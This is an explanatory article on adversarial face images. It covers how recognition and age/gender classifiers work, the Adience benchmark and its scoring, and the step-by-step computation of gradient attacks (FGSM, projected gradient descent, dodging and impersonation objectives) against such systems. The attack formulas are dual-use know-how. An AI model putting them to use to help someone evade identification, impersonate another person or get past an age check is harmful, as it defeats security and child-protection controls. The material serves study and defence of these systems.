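# Adversarial face images and their effect on face recognition, gender classification and age classification

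## What do facial analysis systems compute, and what makes a face image adversarial?

Facial analysis software takes an image of a face and produces information about the person. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts this software by its output. Recognition algorithms help establish who a person is. Classification algorithms assign a category such as sex, and estimation algorithms return a quantity such as age in years. Phones, border gates, police databases and age checks use one or more of these types.

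Most facial analysis systems use neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the network's settings, called weights, using many example photographs. Such networks can be very accurate on ordinary pictures, but a small, carefully chosen change to a picture, often too small for anyone to notice, can make the output wrong. An adversarial face image is a face image that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong identity, gender or age.

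### From a photograph to an output

A colour photograph is stored as a grid of pixels, each with three brightness values, for red, green and blue. A face detector finds the region that contains the face. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes and nose, and rotates and scales the picture until they sit at standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a recognition model from Google, from 98.87% to 99.63% on a standard test of face pairs, which removed about two thirds of the errors. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical version of the procedure, in which software finds five facial points and cuts out an aligned square of 112 by 112 pixels. The neural network's only input is the 37,632 colour values in that square.

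A recognition network turns those numbers into a much shorter list, the embedding. ArcFace's embedding has 512 entries, while Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used 128. Training arranges the embeddings so that photographs of one person lie close together and photographs of different people lie far apart. Schroff and colleagues trained on triplets: a photograph a, a second photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of somebody else. They adjusted the weights so that, for as many triplets as possible,

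‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where f(x) is the embedding of image x and 0.2 is a margin that keeps different people apart. Deng and colleagues took another route. They trained a network to sort photographs into thousands of known people, with a penalty that squeezes each person's photographs into a tighter cluster, and then discarded the final sorting layer. Either way, the finished network measures likeness between faces in general. As Grother and colleagues stress, it has no built-in notion of a particular person, and in use it mostly processes people who were absent from its training data.

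A gender or age classifier keeps its final layer. That layer produces one raw score z for each class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

If Anna's photograph yields raw scores of 2.0 for "female" and 1.0 for "male", the probabilities are 73% and 27%, and the output is "female". If altering the photograph changes the scores to 1.4 and 1.6, the probabilities become 45% and 55%, and the output changes to "male". The probabilities add up to 100%, so even a picture that resembles none of the classes gets a label. Age classifiers work the same way with more classes, such as the age groups in Adience, a public benchmark of face photographs. A classifier needs only one photograph, whereas a recognition system compares at least two.

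### Scores, thresholds and errors

To compare two faces, a recognition system computes a similarity score from their embeddings. A common choice is cosine similarity,

s(x, y) = f(x) · f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖)

which equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The operator of the system sets a threshold, and a pair that scores at or above it counts as a match. FaceNet uses squared distance instead, so that a lower value means a closer likeness, and Schroff and colleagues illustrate it with a few difficult pairs that a threshold of 1.1 separates correctly. Because FaceNet's embeddings all have length one, a squared distance d corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − d/2, and the threshold of 1.1 becomes 0.45.

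Verification compares a new face with the stored embedding of one claimed identity. For example, Anna's phone might store an embedding of her face and unlock when a new face reaches a similarity threshold of 0.45 (the scores here are invented). In daylight Anna scores 0.68 and the phone unlocks. In a dim corridor she scores 0.41 and it stays locked, which is a false non-match. Her sister scores 0.47 and unlocks it, which is a false match. Raising the threshold to 0.50 would keep the sister out, but Anna still couldn't unlock the phone in the corridor. Any threshold low enough to accept Anna there, such as 0.40, would also accept her sister, because her sister's score is higher.

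Over a large test set, the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below it. Neither rate is very informative without the other, so NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing comparison of algorithms with tables dated March 2025, sets each algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 100,000 different-person pairs match, then measures how many same-person pairs fail to match.

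Identification is a one-to-many search: the system compares a face with every face in a database or on a watch-list, such as a casino's list of banned gamblers. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications*, a majority of search algorithms simply run all the one-to-one comparisons and return the candidates above a threshold. The chances of error then pile up. If each comparison has a false match rate F, and the comparisons are independent, a search of N strangers' faces produces at least one false match with probability

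1 − (1 − F)^N

At a false match rate F of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% for a database of 10,000 people and 63% for one of 100,000. Large databases therefore need a stricter threshold than phones do. A stricter threshold makes it harder to pass as someone else, but it also means that a smaller drop in score is enough for the system to miss a person. Some police searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, and a human examiner decides among them.

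The two errors also have different consequences. When a phone makes a false non-match, its owner usually just has to try again, but a false match lets a stranger in. Grother and colleagues point out that in a search for passport fraud, a false match can lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation, while a false non-match benefits the fraudster.

### What the attacker changes, and how much

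Research on adversarial images began with ordinary image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with hardly perceptible changes that cause misclassification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a fast way to compute them in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In October 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues applied the idea to face recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime*, using patterned eyeglass frames. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) treats their work as the foundation of physical attacks in this field.

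The 2013 result was surprising because researchers had assumed that if a network classifies a picture correctly, it will give an almost identical picture the same label. Szegedy and colleagues found visually almost indistinguishable counterexamples for every sample they tried, on all the networks they studied. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests that the weakness extends beyond those early models to most convolutional networks, a standard design for image processing.

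In symbols, the attacker starts from an image x and produces

x′ = x + δ

where δ, the perturbation, is the change to each pixel value. Researchers usually limit its size. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any one pixel value may change, as a fraction of the pixel range. A budget of 8/256 allows a value of 120, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, to end up anywhere between 112 and 128. All 37,632 values in the ArcFace crop may move at once, each up or down as the attacker chooses. The budget makes experiments comparable, since a model that fails at 2/256 is more fragile than one that holds out until 16/256. It is only a rough stand-in for invisibility, however, and notation varies between papers. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the overall length of the perturbation rather than its largest entry, and Kilany and Mahfouz write ε for the perturbation itself.

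An attacker's chances also depend on what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the target model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, they don't have the weights, but they may be able to submit images and observe the results. They may instead compute the image against a substitute model and rely on transfer, which means that the same image also causes an error in the target. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) consider full access often impractical in real settings in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*. White-box results are still useful for measuring how much damage a well-informed attacker could do.

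Szegedy and colleagues found partial transfer in 2013, when they computed adversarial images of handwritten digits against one small network and fed them to another. Images computed against the wider of two similar networks caused errors on the narrower one in 20.3% of cases, while images computed against the narrower network caused errors on the wider one in 6.6%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either. A high success rate against a model whose weights the attacker holds is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the attack would work on a commercial system whose weights are secret.

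An attack on face recognition aims either at dodging, where the system misses the person's true identity, or at impersonation, where it matches the person to a chosen other identity. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, equate dodging with the wider literature's untargeted attacks and impersonation with its targeted attacks. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation". *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) notes that people may dodge to protect their privacy from excessive surveillance. Gender and age classifiers do not identify people, so an attacker aims for any wrong class or for a particular one, such as an older age group.

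In face recognition, an altered photograph can match another person and still match the person it shows, because the system scores each pair of images separately. This can't happen with a classifier that outputs a single label. Suppose Anna alters her photograph to impersonate a man named Ben, and the result scores 0.52 against Ben's stored photograph and 0.49 against her own. With a threshold of 0.45, it matches both. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports that in the black-box setting, most images from earlier impersonation methods matched the new identity but still matched the original one. A success rate for impersonation is therefore no evidence of success at dodging, which means no longer matching oneself, and vice versa.

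### Changing the file and changing the face

A digital attack alters the image file after the camera has taken the picture. A physical attack alters the scene before the camera takes it, for example with glasses, hats, stickers, make-up or projected light. Wang and colleagues write the physical case as

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where M is a mask that equals 1 on the altered area and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern on that area. Outside the mask, the picture stays as it was. Inside it, the pattern replaces the original pixels altogether, so the small per-pixel budgets of digital attacks do not normally apply. A physical attacker makes a large change to a small part of the face, and the change may be plainly visible as long as it passes for an ordinary object.

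Someone who uploads a profile picture controls every pixel, while someone who walks past a street camera controls only her own appearance. Anything she wears to fool the system has to work after printing, in changing light and from different angles. Wang and colleagues consider faint changes across a whole image impractical for this because they are hard to print and hard for a camera to capture accurately. A result on image files therefore shows a weakness in the model, but a separate test is needed to find out whether it carries over to a live camera.

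### Ordinary errors, deepfakes and spoofs

Face recognition systems make mistakes even on images that nobody has altered to fool them. NIST lists poor lighting and a camera that hasn't been adjusted for a very tall or short person among the causes of false non-matches. It notes that false matches occur even in pristine photographs, mainly because two people look alike. In an adversarial image, someone has chosen the change for its effect on the system. That effect depends on more than the size of the change. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a digit classifier's accuracy to 0%, whereas accuracy was still 51% under random noise some sixteen times as large, which left the digits hardly readable.

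Deepfakes change what people see as well as the model's output. Kilany and Mahfouz use "digital manipulation" for methods that swap one person's face for another's, transfer expressions, edit attributes such as age or hair, or synthesise a whole face. After a successful face swap, viewers believe they are looking at the other person. A typical adversarial image changes only the model's output, so viewers still see the original person and notice nothing.

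A printed-photo spoof can succeed even when the recognition model works as intended. If Anna holds a photograph of Ben up to a camera, the embedding will resemble Ben's because the picture shows Ben. The system fails because it lacks a reliable check that a live person is present. Specialists call this kind of spoof a presentation attack, a term that also covers masks and video replays.

These boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. Kilany and Mahfouz list eyeglasses and cosmetic disguise under spoofing, while Wang and colleagues count specially patterned glasses as adversarial attacks. Editing a photograph to make a face look twenty years older will change an age model's output, but it may change a human's guess just as much. In that case, it is hard to say that the model is wrong.

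Make-up is the hardest case to classify, because the camera records cosmetics on skin whether they are an adversarial attack or an ordinary disguise. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes earlier work that used a model's gradients to design lipstick for impersonation, which is an adversarial attack by any definition. Somebody who paints on wrinkles by eye to look older is wearing an ordinary disguise. It helps to know whether anyone used a model's output to choose the alteration, and whether a human observer would still answer correctly, but these two criteria can conflict. A crude beard drawn on a child's face with a pencil may convince no adult and involve no calculation. If the child draws it to get past an age check and the age estimate rises, the image still falls within the broad definition of an adversarial face image.

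## What does the Adience benchmark contain, and what do its scores mean?

Adience is a public collection of 26,580 face images of 2,284 people, labeled by age group and gender. Researchers use it to train and compare age and gender classifiers, and some attacks target models trained on it. *Age and Gender Estimation of Unfiltered Faces* (Eidinger, Enbar and Hassner, 2014) introduced it because the images in existing collections were too controlled or posed. FG-NET, an older standard set, held about 1,000 images of 82 people taken under controlled conditions. PubFig held nearly 60,000 images, but of only 200 celebrities, most of them posing for the press. Age estimates on the controlled sets were already so accurate that new methods had little room to show improvement.

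### From phone albums to labelled faces

The images come from about 200 public albums on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Owners of an iPhone 5 or later could let the phone upload every picture automatically, and could choose to publish the album under a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse on stated terms. Because nobody had picked out the good shots, the albums include pictures that an owner would normally delete, such as those that are blurred, badly lit or show people facing sideways.

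Eidinger and colleagues ran a standard face detector on each photo at every 5 degrees of rotation, since people often tilt the phone when they take a selfie. A second program then looked for 68 landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. The team discarded any face on which this step failed, and any face turned more than 45 degrees to the side. The photos are "unfiltered" only in the sense that their owners had not sorted them. Faces that the software of 2014 could not find are missing from the benchmark. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) warn that systematic errors in a face detector carry over into any dataset built with it.

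Annotators labelled each face by hand for age, gender and identity. They used the image and any context they could find, including tags, accompanying text and other photos in the same album.

The 26,580 "photos" in Adience are face crops. Harvey and LaPlace (2021), whose project Exposing.ai traces the origins of face datasets, counted 10,805 different photographs from 168 Flickr accounts.

### Adding up the table

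Eidinger and colleagues broke the collection down by age group and gender. Their counts are below, with the column sums recalculated.

| Age group | Images with an age label | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 2,519 | 745 | 682 |
| 4–6 | 2,163 | 928 | 1,234 |
| 8–13 | 2,301 | 934 | 1,360 |
| 15–20 | 1,655 | 734 | 919 |
| 25–32 | 4,950 | 2,308 | 2,589 |
| 38–43 | 2,350 | 1,294 | 1,056 |
| 48–53 | 830 | 392 | 433 |
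| 60 and over | 875 | 442 | 427 |
| Recalculated sum | 17,643 | 7,777 | 8,700 |
| Total as printed | none | 8,192 | 9,411 |

Only 17,643 of Adience's images, about two thirds, fall into one of the eight age groups, so a study of age classification cannot use the full collection.

The printed gender totals, 8,192 and 9,411, exceed the column sums by 415 and 711. They might include faces with a gender label but no age group, though that wouldn't explain why the paper prints a combined total of 19,487 when the two add up to 17,603. At least one printed figure must be wrong, and the counts for the separate groups are safer to use.

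The benchmark has more than one version. According to its download page, *Unfiltered faces for gender and age classification*, in November 2014 the team corrected errors in the files that divide the data, and that December it corrected a number of wrong gender labels. The team left the old files online for comparison. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, list 17,516 age-labelled images, 127 fewer than the original table.

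The groups also differ greatly in size. People aged 25 to 32 account for 28% of the age-labelled images and people aged 48 to 53 for 5%. Picking one of the eight groups at random would be right 12.5% of the time, but always answering "25–32" would be right 28% of the time. An accuracy of 40% is therefore more than three times chance but only 12 points better than always answering "25–32". For gender, always answering "female" would be right for about 53% of the images that have both age and gender labels.

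### Five folds, with each album kept whole

The benchmark has a fixed test procedure. Eidinger and colleagues divided the images into five parts, called folds, and kept all the images from each album in the same fold. A researcher trains a model on four folds, tests it on the fifth, repeats this until every fold has served as the test set, and averages the five results.

Albums tend to show the same few people repeatedly, often in the same clothes and room. If one person's photos were split between the training and test data, a model could get their age right by recognising them. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Age and Gender Estimation from Face and Ocular Smartphone Images*, point out that no identity appears in more than one album, so keeping albums in separate folds also keeps people in separate folds.

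Keeping each album within a single fold makes the folds uneven. In the 11,299 roughly frontal images that Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues used, one fold has a single picture of a child aged 0–2 while another has 441. The share of people aged 25–32 ranges from 20% in one fold to 40% in another, so a classifier that always answered "25–32" would score twice as high on the second. Age accuracy commonly varies by four or five percentage points from fold to fold, so a one- or two-point lead over another paper is weak evidence of a better method.

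### Exact and one-off accuracy

Exact accuracy is the share of faces that a model places in the correct age group. One-off accuracy also counts the groups on either side as correct. A confusion matrix, which sets the true groups against the predicted ones, shows where the two come from. Here is one for 100 faces and four of the eight groups, with invented numbers:

| True group | Predicted 8–13 | Predicted 15–20 | Predicted 25–32 | Predicted 38–43 |
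|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 15–20 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 25–32 | 1 | 5 | 28 | 6 |
| 38–43 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

The diagonal holds 12 + 8 + 28 + 8 = 56 faces, so exact accuracy is 56%. One-off accuracy also counts the 34 faces one column away from the diagonal, so it is 90%.

This model classifies 56% of all faces correctly, but the average of its four group rates is 52.5%. The overall figure is higher because the model does well on the largest group, ages 25–32, where it gets 70% right, compared with only 40% for ages 15–20. Eidinger and colleagues define exact accuracy as the mean "across all age groups", which could describe either calculation. A model that always answered "25–32" would score 28% over all faces but 12.5% as a group average.

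One-off accuracy is a lenient measure. Answering "25–32" for every face in Adience scores about 51%, because the answer also counts as correct for everyone in the 15–20 and 38–43 groups. The size of the accepted error also varies. The measure accepts placing a two-year-old in the 4–6 group, which may be only two years out, but also placing a 25-year-old in the 38–43 group, which is at least 13 years out.

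### Scores from 2014 to 2026

Eidinger and colleagues also reported the first results. They described each face by the patterns of light and dark around its pixels and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap. Their best exact accuracy was 45.1%, with a one-off accuracy of 79.5%. They judged that a human observer could estimate most of the ages that their system got badly wrong. A year later Levi and Hassner applied a small convolutional network, and its results are shown here as Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues list them.

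| Method | Exact age | One-off age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the largest class | 28% | 51% | 53% |
| Eidinger and colleagues (2014) | 45.1% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Levi and Hassner (2015) | 50.7% | 84.7% | 86.8% |
| Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues (2026), frontal faces | 57.6% | 95.2% | 88.1% |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | 80.9% | not reported | not tested |

In 2014, Eidinger and colleagues scored 76.1% on gender when they trained and tested on the full Adience set. Later papers often give the 2014 baseline as 77.8%, but that figure comes from training on frontal faces from another collection and testing on Adience's frontal faces.

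The three figures for Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues are the best of several models. They started from networks trained to recognise people and adapted them to age and gender. For age they also tried a training penalty that grows with the size of the mistake:

loss = −log p_y + 20 · Σ p_j · ((j − y)/7)²

Here y is the number of the true group, from 1 to 8, and p_j is the probability that the model gives to group j. Probability placed one group away has a weight of 1/49 before the multiplication by 20, and probability placed seven groups away has the largest weight. This penalty raised the one-off accuracy of their largest network from 94.0% to 95.2%, while its exact accuracy stayed near 57%. One-off accuracy rose in every combination of network and image region that they tested, and exact accuracy rose in most. For the smallest network on full faces, exact accuracy rose from 52.7% to 56.5%.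 The mid-sized network, given only crops of the two eyes, reached 59.0% exact accuracy. This is slightly above the best full-face result, but the difference is well within the variation between folds.

Li and colleagues tested multimodal language models, which give text answers to written questions about a picture. When asked directly for the age group, four such models were right for 45% to 58% of the faces. The models' internal activations held much more information about age than their answers did, so Li and colleagues trained small add-on modules to estimate age from six internal layers and used that estimate to adjust the model's scores for the possible answers. With this correction, Qwen2.5-VL, one of the models, reached 80.9% accuracy under the official five folds.

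That would be a very large advance on 57.6%, and it needs independent confirmation. Every wrong answer is off by at least one group, so the average error, measured in groups, can't be smaller than the share of wrong answers. For one variant of their method, Li and colleagues report 75.0% exact accuracy and an average error of 0.231 groups, but the lowest average error possible at that accuracy is 0.250. They may have computed the two figures in different ways. The figures for the 80.9% result are compatible with each other. A model trained on huge numbers of web images may also have seen some of these photographs before, since they have been online for more than a decade, and separating the folds by album can't prevent that.

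Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues list several higher scores and explain why they are hard to compare. Benkaddour (2021) reported 91.8% exact accuracy, but merged the eight age groups into six and had pictures of the same people in the training and test sets. Gyawali and colleagues (2020) reported 71.0% on their own random-style split of the data, with 80% of each age class used for training. MiVOLO, a model from 2023, scored 68.7% for age and 96.5% for gender after training on 500,000 images from a different, proprietary collection. Singh and Singh (2024) reported 84.9% for age and 96.6% for gender, and the only difference that Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues mention is a far larger network. A claim to hold the record on Adience therefore means little unless it specifies the subset of images, the division into folds and any outside training data.

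### What the labels leave out

Adience's age groups omit 22 of the first 60 years of life: ages 3, 7, 14, 21–24, 33–37, 44–47 and 54–59. People of these ages have no correct label in this scheme. These ages lie at the boundaries between groups, where a classifier would have the most trouble, so a score on Adience probably overstates how well the same model would sort a shop's customers, who can be any age. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can tell minors from adults, because the 15–20 group includes both.

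The labels are annotators' judgments, so accuracy on Adience measures agreement with those annotators. They had more information than a model does, since they could read captions and look through the rest of the album. Eidinger and colleagues don't report how often two annotators agreed, so it is hard to say how close to 100% a model could reasonably get.

Adience labels gender as male or female. Annotators left the label blank for 1,092 of the 2,519 children aged 0–2, which is sensible because a baby's face often doesn't show its gender. A classifier trained with two classes must choose one anyway. Buolamwini and Gebru criticise such binary labels as reductive and note that they do not address transgender identities. A gender score on Adience measures how often a model matches an annotator's impression of a face, not whether it gets the person's gender identity right.

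### Who is in the photographs, and who agreed

Buolamwini and Gebru examined Adience's skin tones in 2017. One of them assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which dermatologists use to classify skin, based on a single image. Of the 2,194 people whose picture was clear enough, 1,892 (86.2%) had one of the three lighter types and 302 (13.8%) had one of the three darker types. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of the total and darker-skinned men 6.4%. (A caption in the paper gives 4.4% for darker-skinned women in Adience, but the chart above it shows that this figure belongs to another dataset.) Individual labels near the middle of the scale are uncertain, because only one person labelled the images and the lighting varies between them, but this uncertainty can't explain such a large overall imbalance.

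An average score can hide poor results for a group this small. If a gender classifier were right for 90% of lighter-skinned faces and 60% of darker-skinned ones, and each group's share of the images matched its share of the people, the classifier's overall score would still be about 86%. The groups' actual shares of the images are unknown, because Buolamwini and Gebru counted people, and some people appear in many more photos than others.

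Of the age-labelled images, 6,983 (40%) show someone aged 13 or under. The Flickr account owners chose to make their albums public, but the people pictured may not have agreed to appear in a research dataset, and small children could not have agreed. Harvey and LaPlace found that over 9,000 of the 10,805 photographs are now marked "All Rights Reserved". The notices changed after the collection, so they do not prove that the researchers broke a licence in 2014, but most of the photographs are no longer offered under the terms that made the dataset possible. Harvey and LaPlace also counted more than 100 research projects that have used Adience, several of them with ties to defence or commercial organisations.

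### Clean scores and adversarial images

All the scores above are for clean images, meaning photographs that nobody has altered to fool a model. For a classifier f, an image x and its label y, the two relevant quantities are:

clean accuracy = share of test images for which f(x) = y

robust accuracy = share of test images for which f(x + δ) = y for every perturbation δ within the budget ε

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the permitted perturbations include making no change at all. The definitions imply no other relationship between the two. A model with 57% clean accuracy might keep all of it under attack or lose all of it, and two models that give identical answers on every Adience photograph can differ completely when the pixels are altered. Adience's test folds contain only pictures as the phones took them, so its scores don't measure robust accuracy. Szegedy and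 colleagues showed how large the gap can be when they reduced a digit classifier's accuracy to 0% with altered images.

Readers still need the clean score to interpret the result of an attack. A model with 57.6% exact accuracy already gets 42.4% of the faces wrong, so if it misclassified half of the adversarial images, the attack would have done very little damage. A fairer count includes only the faces that the model classified correctly before the attack. The result also depends on which accuracy measure is used. An attack that moved every correctly classified face into an adjacent age group would cut exact accuracy sharply without lowering one-off accuracy.

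## How is an adversarial face image computed?

Attacks on neural networks reuse the mathematics of training. To train a classifier, researchers define a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual choice is

J(x, y) = −ln p_y

where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class y. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 45% gives 0.80. Training holds the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the photograph to raise it.

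### One step along the gradient

The gradient of the loss, written ∇ₓJ, contains one number for each pixel value, which shows how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, computes all of these numbers in a single backward pass through the network. If g_i is the gradient for pixel value i, a first-order expansion of the loss for a small perturbation δ gives

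J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σ g_i δ_i

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no δ_i exceeds the budget ε in either direction. Each term depends on only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Where g_i is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε, and where it is negative, to lower it by ε. The result is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

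x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Suppose a picture has only three pixel values, with gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01, and ε is 0.1. The changes are +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.01) = 0.071. The third value hardly affects the loss, but it changes as much as the others because ε limits each value separately. If ε limited the overall length of the perturbation instead, changing each value in proportion to its gradient would give the largest predicted rise.

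### A worked example with 154,587 inputs

In a linear model, the effect of a perturbation on the score is exactly the sum of its effects pixel by pixel. Imagine a gender classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the class it favours. A colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 inputs. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.001 and ε is 4/256. If the attacker moves every pixel value against the sign of its weight, the log-odds fall by

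154,587 × 0.001 × 4/256 ≈ 2.4

A prediction with 90% probability has log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2. The attack lowers them to about −0.2, a probability of about 45%, so the predicted class changes.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by the same 4/256. Most of the effects cancel. If all the weights are the same size, the typical shift is

√154,587 × 0.001 × 4/256 ≈ 0.006

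which moves a 90% prediction by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The two perturbations are equally large at every pixel, but the one that follows the signs of the weights has almost 400 times the effect.

The weights here are invented, but Goodfellow and colleagues tested a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered with a budget of 0.25, a much larger change than the one above.

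### Choosing a wrong class

The fast gradient sign method pushes the image away from the correct class without choosing a destination. The least-likely-class step pushes it towards the class that the model considers least probable, y_LL:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_LL))

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for a chosen wrong class, such as "60 and over" for a toddler's photograph. This method doesn't need the true label, and it lets the attacker aim for a bigger mistake than a move to the neighbouring age group. When there are only two classes and the model's answer is correct, the method adds nothing, because lowering the loss for "male" gives the same perturbation as raising the loss for "female".

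It is unclear whether the least-likely-class step is a weaker attack than the fast gradient sign method. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that it is much weaker, but Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found no such gap on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their standard network misclassified about 69% to 73% of the images after one least-likely-class step and about 63% to 69% after one fast gradient sign step.

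*Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (Liao, 2018), which tests attacks on Adience, has two errors in its formulas. Liao prints the least-likely-class step with a plus sign, which would make the least likely class even less likely. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, print the correct minus sign, as do Kurakin and colleagues. Liao also gives the name "R+Step-LL" to a formula that uses the true label, which makes it a fast gradient sign step with a random start. This error probably comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who introduce one formula under both names, "R+FGSM (alternatively, R+Step-LL)", but print only the version with the true label. Liao's pseudocode also uses the true label, so Liao's age results are best read as results for the randomised gradient sign step.

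### Starting from a random point

That randomised step has two parts:

x₁ = x + α · (a random +1 or −1 for each pixel value)

x′ = x₁ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓJ(x₁, y))

The two parts together stay within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues added the random part because the loss can curve sharply very close to a photograph, so the gradient there predicts poorly how the loss changes slightly further away. They and Liao both set α to ε/2. The two movements then either add up to ε or cancel out, so about half of the pixel values end up unchanged.

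On a linear model the random part would be a waste, and the shift in the worked example would fall from 2.4 to 1.2. On real networks it helped. Tramèr and colleagues measured error rates on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16/256, for three networks with no special defence:

| Network | One least-likely-class step | Random start, then one step | Two steps, no random start |
|---|---|---|---|
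| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |

The random start takes almost no computation, whereas a second step requires a second gradient. Later work often randomizes the size of each starting change as well as its direction. In tests on handwritten digits, *Fast is better than free* (2020) found that this kind of start was the most useful change to the original method when using the attack to train more resistant models.

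### Many small steps

An iterated attack takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_(t+1) = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x_t, y)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. This method is usually called projected gradient descent, because clipping projects the image back into the permitted range. Recomputing the gradient after each step lets the attack follow a curved loss, which a single large step can't do.

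Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by one brightness level per step. When the total change to each pixel value was limited to 8 levels out of 255, ten steps towards the least likely class reduced a standard ImageNet network's accuracy to 1.8%, compared with 27.2% after a single step of 8 levels. Repeated steps away from the true label only reduced it to 26.4%.

No gradient method guarantees the worst possible image, since it may get stuck at a point from which every small step lowers the loss. To examine this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The final images differed widely, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. These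 results are good experimental support for using the method as a test, but they aren't a proof.

### Objectives for face recognition

A recognition network has no score for "Anna", so the attacker works with the similarity between embeddings. Let s be the cosine similarity, r a stored photograph of the person in the picture, and t a photograph of somebody else. One-step versions of the two attacks are

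dodging: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x, r))

impersonation: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x, t))

If Anna scores 0.68 against her stored photograph and the threshold is 0.45, her score has to fall by just over 0.23 for her to dodge the system. A stranger who scores 0.05 against that photograph has to gain 0.40 to impersonate her. Random starts and repeated steps work as before.

If a dodging attacker uses the photograph they are altering as the reference r, the similarity starts at 1, its maximum. The gradient there is zero, so the first step has no direction to follow. Attacks on classifiers don't have this problem. Starting from a randomly perturbed copy of the photograph solves it, as does using a second photograph of the same person as r.

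A system may also hold several photographs of Anna. To dodge it, she has to bring every one of those similarities below the threshold, so a sensible objective is to lower the highest of them. And since an altered picture can match Ben while still matching Anna, an attacker who wants to do both has to combine the two aims, for example by raising

s(x′, t) − λ · s(x′, r)

where λ sets how much weight dodging gets.

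Some methods reduce the distance between two internal representations instead of directly raising a similarity score. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) did this with pictures of objects, altering one picture until a network's internal representation of it resembled that of a target picture. With an ordinary network, the altered picture still looked more like the original than the target. If a face recognition network's embeddings all have length one, reducing the distance between two embeddings also raises their cosine similarity, so the same procedure is an impersonation attack.

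### The fast flipping attribute method

Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, designed an attack for yes-or-no facial attributes such as "male" or "young". They trained a separate network for each of the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face images. Each network returns one score f(x), and a positive score means yes. To turn a yes into a no, the attack follows the gradient of that score downwards:

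δ = −w · ∂f(x)/∂x

If the score is negative, the step has to raise it. The attacker doubles the step size w until the answer changes, then repeatedly halves the last interval to find the smallest w that changes it. The step uses the gradient itself, not just its sign, so pixel values with larger gradients change more. The change to each pixel has no fixed limit.

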